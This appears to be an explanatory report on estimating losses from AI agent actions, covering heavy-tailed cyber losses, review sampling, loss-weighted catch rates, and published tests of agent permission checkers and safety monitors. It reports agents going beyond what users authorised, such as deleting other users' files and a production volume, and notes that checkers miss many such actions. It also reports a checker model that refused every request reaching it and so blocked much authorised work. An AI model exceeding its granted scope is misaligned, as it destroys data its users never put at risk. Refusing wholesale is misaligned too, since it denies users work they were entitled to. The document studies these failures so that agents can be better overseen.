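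The paper gives a median loss of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, about 160 times as much. But the mean seems to come from a lognormal curve that the researchers fitted to the data. The averages they give for each category of event combine to a mean of about $10.8 million, or 100 times the median. Even with thousands of losses in the data, the first estimate of the mean is more than 50% higher than the second.

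The dataset has gaps, partly because companies often avoid reporting incidents to protect their reputation. About 83% of the events took place in the United States, where disclosure rules are stricter. The number of events falls after 2016 in every sector, which Shevchenko and colleagues attribute to reporting delays rather than better security. The 3.5% of events with a known cost are unlikely to be typical, since costs become public through channels such as lawsuits and fines.

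Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, applied the Hill estimator and the generalised Pareto distribution to the same source, using the 3,792 losses for which they knew the company's revenue and number of employees. Across a range of cut-offs, their Hill estimates were mostly below 0.5 for nearly every event type and business sector, which indicates a tail even heavier than the range in the table implies.

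The choice of cut-off probably explains part of this. In the figures from Shevchenko and colleagues, 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. Losses above $100 million are 3.6 times rarer than losses above $10 million, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.55. Losses above $1 billion are 8.2 times rarer than losses above $100 million, which corresponds to an index of 0.92. The second index describes the far tail better, but only about eight losses exceed $1 billion, so its typical error is around 0.3.

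To fit the generalised Pareto distribution, Malavasi and colleagues used the lowest cut-off at which a statistical test didn't reject the fit. This discarded 63% of the losses from unauthorised contact or disclosure, leaving 530, and 14% of those from malicious data breaches, leaving 619. Several smaller categories needed no cut-off, but one of them, errors in configuring IT systems, had only 57 losses, and a test with so little data will rarely reject the fit.

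### What exists for AI agents

Nothing comparable exists for AI agents yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes incident data as scarce but growing, and says that public databases rarely if ever include exact costs. Actuarial tables, which insurers use to price ordinary risks, are still immature. Some of the report's many co-authors work at the insurers QBE and Generali or at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in this market.

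Trout and colleagues report that an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. They caution that these indices are noisy and combine very different kinds of event.

The worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature. It blamed the statements for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over deaths could also settle for millions each. Trout and colleagues call these cases "signs of thickening tails" and argue that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control the worst risks.

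The evidence for this is thin. Most of these cases concern what a chatbot or search feature told people, which is different from an agent deleting a database. The largest loss would also tend to grow as incidents became more common, even if the tail stayed the same. With Pareto losses and an α of 1.1, the largest loss is typically about 3.5 times as large when there are four times as many losses. A few lawsuits can't show whether α has changed, but they do show that single harms in the millions are plausible.

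More data may not settle the question, because the agents keep changing. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a loss history goes out of date quickly. If a company needs decades of harm data to estimate α, it will never have enough from the same agent.

Insurers have estimated risks from very little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest using simulated tasks to estimate how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks on it to estimate how badly it fails. They also suggest estimating costs from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such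 as data breaches or bad financial advice.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

If an AI model passes 1,000 test queries, the rule of three can only put an upper bound of about 1 in 333 on its failure rate. But researchers can get more than a pass or fail from each query by sending it thousands of times or calculating how likely the model was to give a particular answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that a small test doesn't contain. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values in the test, assuming that −ln p for the riskiest queries falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

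For example, suppose that the riskiest 1% of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities (p) of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times as large. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold steps in rarity gives 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 49, far higher than that of any test query.

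In the main experiment, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a curve fitted to all the test queries. As with losses, a curve that fits the ordinary cases can be badly wrong about the extreme ones.

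Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions such as "act as a health assistant" could make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Their worst-case forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler curve. Most experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

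Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tackle that cost. Some harmful answers are so rare that a researcher would have to sample 10,000 responses to see one. They therefore alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives such answers often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version produces a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the real model produces it 0.002% of the time, each appearance counts as 0.002/20, or 1/10,000. In general, the estimate from k sampled answers is

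(1/k) × Σ (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe model), summed over the harmful answers.

Tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests showed that ordinary testing misses many harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The reweighting method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

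Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. Rephrasing one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same request differently. To predict the worst case among new queries, Angell and colleagues calculated F, the share of test queries whose risk was at or below a given level. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is then 1 − F^n. The predictions were accurate, but they were fairly easy to get right. The researchers wrote 25 versions of each request and randomly split all the versions between the test queries and the new ones, so nearly every new query was a rewording of a test query.

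Neither method is ready to estimate p for a company's agents. Both assume that test queries resemble those the model will receive in use, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or employees find new uses for the model. The second method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't have. The experiments covered single answers, not long sequences of actions. Even a perfect forecast of how often an agent tries to delete something would leave S unknown.

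### Sampling the actions that ran without review

A company can also check some of the actions it lets through, which would reveal harms that nobody reported, such as an unnoticed wrong figure. In the running example, a random 1% of the low tier is 10,000 actions a month, which cost $50,000 to review. The tier has ten harmful actions a month, so the sample contains 0.1 of them on average. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewers would recognise about one harmful action a year, at a cost of around $625,000 per harmful action recognised.

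Reviews that find no harm still lower the upper bound on the probability of harm, but this takes time. Reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful actions, so a month of 10,000 reviews with no harm found counts as 8,000 and gives a bound of 1 in 2,667. A second such month would lower the bound to 1 in 5,333, well below the break-even probability of 1 in 3,520. If mean severity were $337,000, the company would need about 20 such months and $1 million to bring the bound down to break-even.

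The company may do better by reviewing more of the actions that look dangerous. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of the tier contains half of the harmful actions, and the company divides its 10,000 reviews equally between this group and the rest. It then reviews half of the 10,000 high-scoring actions and about 0.5% of the other 990,000. The sample contains about 2.5 harmful actions a month, 25 times as many as before, for the same $50,000.

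The raw count would now exaggerate the tier's danger, so the company has to reweight it. If it had a probability π of selecting an action, that action counts 1/π times:

estimated total = Σ (harm found ÷ probability of selection).

A harmful action from the high-scoring group counts as 2, and one from the rest counts as 198. Angell and colleagues use the same correction for their unsafe model.

Finding more harmful actions doesn't necessarily improve the estimate of their total number, though. Even if reviewers recognised every harmful action they reviewed, the typical error in the estimate would be about 31 under either design, three times the true number of ten. In the second design, almost all of the error comes from the five harmful actions with low scores, because the sample usually includes none of them, and any that it does include each count as 198 in the estimate.

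The best split for estimating the total is about 900 reviews in the high-scoring group and 9,100 in the rest. That reduces the typical error to about 24, but the sample contains only one harmful action every two months. Reviewing more high-scoring actions finds more examples of what goes wrong, while estimating the overall rate well requires reviewing mostly actions that look safe. A better score would remove this trade-off, because if the top 1% contained 90% of the harmful actions, an equal split would reduce the error to about 14.

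When the amount at stake in each action is known, reviewing a larger share of the high-stakes actions gives a better estimate of losses than sampling uniformly. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions could each cost up to $1 million and the rest at most $1,000 each. A uniform 1% sample would include about ten of the high-stakes actions, and finding a single harmful one could add $100 million to the estimated loss. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $5,000 and remove the need to extrapolate their losses from a sample. The other 9,000 reviews could go to the low-stakes actions, where each harmful action found would be counted 111 times and add at most $111,000.

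Both designs can miss harm from actions that look safe and low-stakes. Opening the file that held PocketOS's token, for example, would have had a low score and a low stake. Every action therefore needs some chance of selection, because reweighting can't correct for a group the company never samples. Reviewers who see one action at a time may also miss harm from a sequence of actions. Sampling helps much more with estimating p than S, since even a complete review of last year's actions can't show how large a once-in-eight-years loss would be.

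Review makes severity hard to estimate in the high tier. Reviewers stop 16 of the 20 harmful actions each month, so the company only learns how much harm the other four cause. If reviewers are better at spotting large harms than small ones, those four will make the tier look safer than it is.

Suppose one in ten high-tier harms would cost $410,000 and the others $10,000 each, which gives the tier's mean of $50,000. Suppose also that reviewers stop 98% of the large harms and 78% of the small ones, which is still 80% overall. The harms that get through would then cost $14,000 on average, and a company that used this figure for S would underestimate the value of review by more than two-thirds.

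Letting a random 1% of high-tier actions run would eventually reveal the true costs, but it would add $8,000 a month in expected losses and produce only one harm every five months. It would be safer to run the stopped actions on an isolated copy of the system and see what they destroy. Where that isn't possible, reviewers can write down what they think each stopped action would have cost.

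## Testing the risk score where the losses are

Written estimates of what each stopped action would have cost also let a company test whether its checks catch the expensive harms. Suppose it tries two automated checks on the same 100 harmful actions, 99 of which would have cost $1,000 each and one $1 million. The first stops the 99 small harms but misses the large one, so it catches 99% of the harmful actions but prevents only 9% of the loss ($99,000 of $1,099,000). The second stops the large harm and 49 of the small ones, so it catches 50% of the harmful actions but prevents 95% of the loss.

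The loss-weighted catch rate, r_L, is the share of expected loss, not of harmful actions, that a check stops. In a test, it is

r_L = (total cost of the harms stopped)/(total cost of all the harms).

It is related to the ordinary catch rate, r, by

r_L = r + Cov(caught, L)/S,

where "caught" is 1 for a harm that the check stops and 0 for one that it misses. The covariance is positive if the check is better at stopping large harms and negative if it is better at stopping small ones. Review prevents an average loss of r_L × pS per action, so the break-even probability is strictly c/(r_L S). The running example could use r because it assumes that a check is equally good at both.

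When the tail is heavy, the share of harmful actions that a check stops can be very different from the share of expected loss that it prevents. In the low tier, the automated check stops 83% of harmful actions. It would prevent 98% of the expected loss if the 17% that it misses were the least costly, but only 15% if they were the most costly. That 15% is $32,700 a month, which is less than the $40,000 that the check costs. A check could even stop 99.95% of the tier's harmful actions and still let through half of the expected loss, because one harm in 2,048 accounts for that half.

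A test set can also contain much less information about r_L than its size suggests. If a check has the same chance of stopping each harm, the number of equally costly harms that would measure r_L with the same precision is

(ΣL)²/Σ(L²).

For the 100 harmful actions above, this comes to 1.2. The result depends almost entirely on whether the check stops the one large harm.

### Forecasting whether and forecasting how much

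A risk score that predicts only whether harm will happen can be accurate without being much use for predicting losses. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, measures the gap. Take some high level of loss, K. The expected loss from harms above K is the integral of x f(x) from K to infinity, where f is the density of the losses. Someone who knows only the chance of passing K might estimate this as K × P(L > K). Taleb shows that as K rises, the true figure divided by this estimate tends to

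α/(α − 1)

for a power-law tail, and to 1 for a thin tail.

Multiplying a harm threshold by how often harms exceed it underestimates the expected loss from those harms. For a bell curve, the true figure is 36% above this estimate at the threshold that one outcome in ten exceeds, and only 6% above it at the threshold that one in 10,000 exceeds. With a tail index of 1.1, the true figure is 11 times the estimate at every threshold. In the running example, the low tier has a harm above $100,000 about 0.135 times a month. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected loss of $13,500 a month from such harms, but the average loss would be about $149,000 a month.

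The probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. Taleb's example is a lognormal quantity, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, with its mean held fixed while its spread grows. As the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 3, the share of outcomes above the mean falls from about 31% to 7%, while their contribution to the total rises from 69% to 93%. If a company's losses changed in this way, fewer harms would exceed $22,000, but they would account for more of its expected loss.

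The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, has the same limitation. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. No single action can add more than 1 to the sum, so missing a $10 million harm counts no more than missing a $2,000 one. The score also stabilizes quickly as cases accumulate, even if the losses don't, so a company could have a steady, excellent score for years before its first ruinous loss.

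A bank that knows the value of a transfer still needs the right probability of fraud to decide whether to investigate. Taleb's conclusion that for most businesses "being calibrated in probability is meaningless" is therefore too strong for choosing a review threshold. But the expected loss pS also depends on the size of the loss, S, which the company has to forecast for a delete command.

### Why one overall score can't verify the tail

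A company might therefore forecast the whole distribution of severity and compare forecasts using a scoring rule. The rule gives each forecast a score once the loss is known, and here lower scores are better. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that every proper scoring rule can give almost the same average score to the true distribution and to one with a much heavier tail.

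The proof mixes in a small share of the heavier tail. Let G be the true distribution, F one with a heavier tail, and H a mixture that draws from F with probability λ and from G otherwise. Write Q(A, B) for the average score of forecast A when the losses come from B. Losses from the mixture come from F a share λ of the time, so

Q(H, H) = λQ(H, F) + (1 − λ)Q(H, G).

Because the rule is proper, H is at least as good a forecast as G when losses come from H, so Q(H, H) ≤ Q(G, H). For the same reason, Q(F, F) ≤ Q(H, F). Putting these together gives

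Q(H, G) − Q(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [Q(G, F) − Q(F, F)].

The left side is the penalty for forecasting H when the truth is G, and the right side shrinks to zero as λ does. But H has the same tail index as F however small λ is, because nearly all losses far enough into the tail come from F.

For example, suppose low-tier severity had a tail index of 2, and someone forecast a mixture that gave 999 parts in 1,000 to the true distribution and one part to a distribution with a tail index of 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast for giving low density to the loss that occurred, the mixture would do worse by at most 0.001 per harm on average. After 1,000 harms, or more than eight years of records, the likelihood ratio in favour of the true forecast would typically be less than three. Yet the mixture's probability of a harm above $100 million is nearly 1,300 times the true one.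 Its mean is also infinite, so the break-even probability falls from 1 in 640 to zero.

A cap on losses removes most of the practical problem in this example. If no harm can cost more than $1 billion, the mixture has a mean of about $4,330 instead of $4,000, and the break-even probability is 1 in 693. The theorem is most worrying for a company that has no limit on its losses, or that wants to learn the tail index itself by comparing forecasts.

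Weighting large losses more heavily doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers proper weighted scores. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that companies often need something less extreme than the tail index. A scoring rule can test forecasts of a high percentile, such as the 95% value at risk. It can also test CVaR, the average loss beyond that percentile, if the company forecasts it together with the value at risk. They warn that even then, the scores may vary so much that ordinary samples are too small to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

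### Checking the tail separately

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extend the negative result to sets of scoring rules used together, then propose a different kind of test. They choose a high level t and split the chance of a very large loss into two parts:

P(L > t + x) = P(L > t) × P(L > t + x, given that L > t).

The first part is about how often large losses occur. The company adds up the probabilities that it forecast for losses above t and divides the actual number of such losses by this sum. The ratio should be close to 1. The second part is about how large those losses are. If F is the forecast distribution, each loss above t gets the value

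z = [F(L) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)],

which is its forecast percentile among large losses. If the forecast is good, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the company forecast low-tier severity with a tail index of 2 when the true index was 1.1, the first check would probably expose the mistake. Out of 1,000 harms, about 13.5 would exceed $100,000, compared with 0.4 under the forecast. The second check would provide much weaker evidence. A $1 million harm would have a z of 0.99, because under the forecast only one large harm in 100 would be that expensive. The true share is one in 12.6, so a sample of 13 or 14 large harms would contain about one. A single surprising value in eight years would suggest that the forecast was wrong but wouldn't prove it.

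Neither check is enough alone. A forecast that gave every large harm half its true probability would pass the check on size but fail the check on frequency. A forecast can also be right in total but wrong about which actions are dangerous. Suppose it predicts five large harms from payments and five from deletions, and the company has one from payments and nine from deletions. The overall ratio is 1, but the ratio is 0.2 for payments and 1.8 for deletions. Allen and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the information available to the forecaster and repeating the checks in each group.

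These checks require a full severity forecast for each action, a recorded cost for each harm, and enough large losses to count. Raising t makes the checks describe the tail better but leaves fewer losses above it. Allen and colleagues use a million simulated observations for some of their clearest plots, and their practical example is European rainfall, which forecasters can check every day. In the running example, the low tier produces a harm above $100,000 only about once in seven months. A company that size can detect a badly wrong severity forecast, but it has too few large losses to confirm that a forecast is roughly right.

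### Risk matrices can rank actions backwards

An organisation without severity forecasts might use a risk matrix instead. This grid combines a likelihood rating, such as "rare" or "likely", with a severity rating, such as "minor" or "major", to give an overall priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

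In this example's matrix, a harm probability of at least 1 in 1,000 counts as "likely" and a severity of at least $100,000 counts as "major". An action gets high priority if its potential harm is both likely and major, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

| Kind of action | Harm probability | Mean severity | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | 1 in 100 | $50 | Medium | $0.50 |
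| Changing a configuration file | 1 in 2,000 | $90,000 | Low | $45 |
| Exporting a customer list | 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | Medium | $5 |

A $5 review that stops 80% of harm is worth doing if the action's expected loss is above $6.25. Only the configuration changes are above that threshold. A company that reviewed every action rated medium or high priority would review the messages and exports but let the configuration changes run without review.

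In this table, the more likely harms are less severe. Cox finds that matrices can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated like this. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that matrices can also misrank risks when the two are independent. Negative correlation seems likely among the actions that an organisation still lets agents take, because it would probably already have fixed or banned any that often caused severe harm.

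Heavy tails make the top severity band especially uninformative. A band for everything above $100,000 gives a $150,000 harm and a $150 million harm the same rating. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* makes the same objection to rankings in which one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others. The ranking can also depend on arbitrary choices. A review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found no standard for scoring the cells and lists ranking reversal among the consequences.

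A better grid would use bands that each span a factor of ten and rank cells by the product of their midpoints. It would put the configuration changes above the messages but level with the exports. The expected losses of two actions in the same cell could still differ by a factor of up to 100. If the company has numbers good enough to draw such a grid, it may as well multiply them and rank the actions directly.

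### Anthropic's test of its classifier

Published tests of the checks that AI agents use today rarely weight errors by how much harm they cause. In March 2026, Anthropic reported how Claude Code's auto-mode classifier performed on three sets of actions, with its quick first stage alone and with the slower second stage added.

| Set of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
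| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic took these 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 17% therefore represents about nine misses. For k misses in n cases, a good approximate 95% range for the true rate is

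[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)]/(n + 3.84).

The Wilson interval for 9 out of 52 is roughly 9% to 30%. It covers only the chance variation in a small sample, so it doesn't allow for dangerous actions that went unnoticed and never entered the set.

The type of case also matters. The classifier's miss rate was three times as high for the real overeager actions as for the synthetic leaks. If Anthropic had combined the two sets, the miss rate would have been about 6%, because the 1,000 synthetic cases far outnumbered the 52 real ones.

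The 17% miss rate counts all 52 actions equally, so the missed actions could account for a much larger or smaller share of the loss. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually detected the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. These mistakes don't sound especially minor. If losses from the 52 actions followed the low tier's distribution, the largest would typically make up about a fifth of the total, so the classifier's decision on that one action could change its loss-weighted catch rate by about 20 percentage points.

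The value of the second stage depends on how much the actions could cost. In the low tier of the running example, adding the second stage to the first avoids about 81,000 false blocks a month, worth $405,000 at $5 each, but increases losses by $22,900. In the high tier, it would avoid only about 160 false blocks, worth $800, and increase losses by $104,000 if no person reviewed those actions. On these figures, the company should use both stages in the low tier and only the stricter first stage in the high tier. This assumes that Anthropic's error rates would apply to both tiers, and to large and small harms alike.

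### Three permission checkers on ambiguous requests

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a harder test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They examined the automated permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code by giving each agent 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, or cleaning up files and code branches. Each task had a set of objects the agent was allowed to change, but the request often didn't specify them. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only that user's files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved it.

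| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | 95% range | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35% to 72% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 85% to 97% | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 64% to 90% | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These results are worse than the miss rates alone suggest, because a checker that blocks harmful and harmless actions equally often is no better than blocking at random. Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, while Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code did better, at 46% and 37%, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for any of the three.

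Most of the trouble came from requests that left out the relevant rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's earlier commands, so the checkers could not have known them. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent was allowed to touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

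| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% over two runs | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, whereas moving a threshold usually lowers one and raises the other. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the sentences stating the scope came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users' own instructions would often be incomplete or mistaken, and Yang and colleagues didn't test instructions like that. The benchmark also deliberately leaves scope ambiguous, so its miss rates are probably higher than those in everyday use.

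Stronger models didn't solve the problem. With a stronger checker, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

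In the running example, the low tier's automated check is no longer worthwhile once it blocks more than about 3.3% of harmless actions, even if it catches 83% of the harmful ones. When Yang and colleagues ran the original checkers on banking and messaging tasks, Codex blocked 0.7% of authorised actions, Claude Code about 12% and Qwen Code about 13%, so only Codex would have been below that limit.

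Codex's remaining misses show how coarse ratings can let harmful actions through. It rates how well the user authorised each action and how much risk the action carries. In the second run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Approving such actions may sometimes be a sensible trade-off, but the company can't tell from a medium rating whether $100 or $100,000 is at stake.

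### How the mix of cases changes the catch rate

Anthropic's classifier looked much better in a test with clearly dangerous commands, where it blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The table compares this with the other results.

| Cases given to Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
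| Synthetic data leaks (March) | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (August) | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Real overeager actions (March) | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Out-of-scope actions under ambiguous requests (November) | 54% | 35% to 72% |

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on the newer Sonnet 5 in November, and Anthropic strengthened it in between. Those changes probably don't explain the spread, since they reduced the miss rate only from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. More likely, some cases are much harder than others. A clearly dangerous command looks wrong by itself, but a command to delete another user's files looks just like a command to delete one's own. Similarly, the PocketOS agent deleted a volume that had the same name in staging and in production.

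A company should therefore weight test results by how often each kind of case occurs in its own operations and how much loss it causes. Suppose that nine-tenths of its harmful actions are clearly dangerous and the rest are ambiguous, and that the classifier misses 11% of the clearly dangerous actions and 54% of the ambiguous ones. It would miss about 15% of harmful actions overall. If the ambiguous actions accounted for 70% of the expected loss, the missed actions would account for about 41% of it.

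### A test by severity band

A better test starts with reporting results separately for cheap and expensive harms. A random sample would include too few expensive ones. Of 200 low-tier harms, only two or three would typically cost more than $100,000, and probably none more than $1 million. The company therefore has to add expensive cases on purpose, for instance by replaying past incidents or staging failures on an isolated copy of its systems. The table gives made-up results for 50 cases in each band.

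| Cost of the harm | Stopped, out of 50 | 95% range for the catch rate | Share of the low tier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to $10,000 | 47 (94%) | 84% to 98% | 15% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 45 (90%) | 79% to 96% | 18% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 40 (80%) | 67% to 89% | 14% |
| Above $1 million | 30 (60%) | 46% to 72% | 54% |

This check stopped 81% of the test cases. It would catch 93% of cases in the low tier's actual mix of harms, where most are small. Weighted by loss, its catch rate would be 73%, give or take about 8 points. Putting around 130 of the 200 test cases in the top band would narrow that margin to 6 points.

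The range assumes that the company knows how much of its expected loss falls in each band. If the tail index were 1.4 instead of 1.1, the top band would hold only 8% of the loss, and the same test results would give a loss-weighted catch rate of 88%. Fifty large losses are often too few to distinguish those two indices, so the company should report the loss-weighted rate for several plausible tail indices. It should also publish the results for each band, which don't depend on the tail index.

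When nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm, a ranked scale is still better than a yes-or-no label. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's run by its worst action, on a scale from 0 to 6. Creating a private draft is a 2, deleting an unrecoverable file is a 3, and sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record of it is a 6. On one benchmark, a defence held the attack success rate to zero but still let an agent's action leak data across a boundary. A scale like this doesn't establish how many 3s are as bad as one 6, so the company still has to assign a loss to each level before it can calculate r_L.

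*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports high-severity errors separately. Adding rules and an AI checker to ordinary permissions reduced those errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent the researchers left out of the calculation. Switching to a larger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, brought no clear further reduction. The estimated change was a rise of 2.1 points, but the range ran from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 8.4, so a worthwhile improvement is still possible.

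### Calibration near the threshold

A wrong probability costs money only if it puts an action on the wrong side of the threshold, so the company should check calibration mostly among actions that score close to the threshold.

Testing the score takes a large sample. At the low tier's break-even probability of 1 in 3,520, the company would have to examine 35,200 actions, at a cost of $176,000, to expect to find ten harmful ones. Finding ten would be consistent with a true probability from about 1 in 7,300 to 1 in 1,900. The company could therefore detect a fivefold error in its score, but not an error of a factor of 1.5. It could also divide the sample into a few groups by score and check whether harm becomes more common as the score rises.

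For actions with a mean severity of $500,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 80,000. At that rate, finding ten harmful actions would take about 800,000 reviews, so ordinary operation can't usefully test the score's calibration for them. The company would have to test the score on staged failures or limit the damage these actions can do.

### Cost curves

The company may also be unsure of its review cost and mean severity, and so of where to set the threshold. It can plot what each score would cost at every plausible threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) does this in simulations where a system has two reports on whether an answer is faulty and must send it to a person or release it. The paper compares several formulas for combining the reports. When a review costs half as much as a released fault, four formulas lead to the same decisions and so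 cost the same. When a review costs a fifth as much, averaging the reports costs 0.182 per answer more than perfect foresight would, against 0.165 for the best formula. A test of accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, would not have shown this difference.

Which of two scores is better can depend on the cost of review. Suppose the riskiest 1,000 low-tier actions account for 20% of the tier's expected loss when ranked by score A and 35% when ranked by score B. For the riskiest 10,000, the shares are 50% under A and 40% under B. Suppose also that the company can review either 1,000 or 10,000 actions, and that human reviewers stop 80% of the harm from the actions they review.

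| Cost of one review | Best monthly saving with score A | Best monthly saving with score B |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $68,000 | $59,600 |
| $5 | $38,000 | $56,600 |
| $20 | $15,200 | $41,600 |

Score A is better if a review costs less than about $2.93, because it is then worth reviewing 10,000 actions. Above that, score B is better. A company that compared the scores only at $2 per review would choose A, which would be the wrong choice if delays later raised the true cost to $5.

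The range of thresholds should cover only those the company might use. If a review costs between $2 and $20, and mean severity is between $6,600 and $27,000, the break-even probability is between 1 in 10,800 and 1 in 264. As Tammet and colleagues explain, the Brier score is equivalent to the average cost of wrong decisions over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Less than 0.4% of that weight falls in the company's range, so the Brier score mostly measures performance at thresholds the company won't use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores that average only over a chosen range, and provides software to calculate them. These versions still treat every error at a given threshold as equally costly, so the company should calculate them separately for each severity band.

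### Small counts and repeated runs

An AI checker can give different answers to the same question, and the usual uncertainty ranges leave out this variation. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16. A company that ran the test once before an update and once after could easily mistake this variation for a change in quality. Running each case several times and averaging the results gives a fairer comparison.

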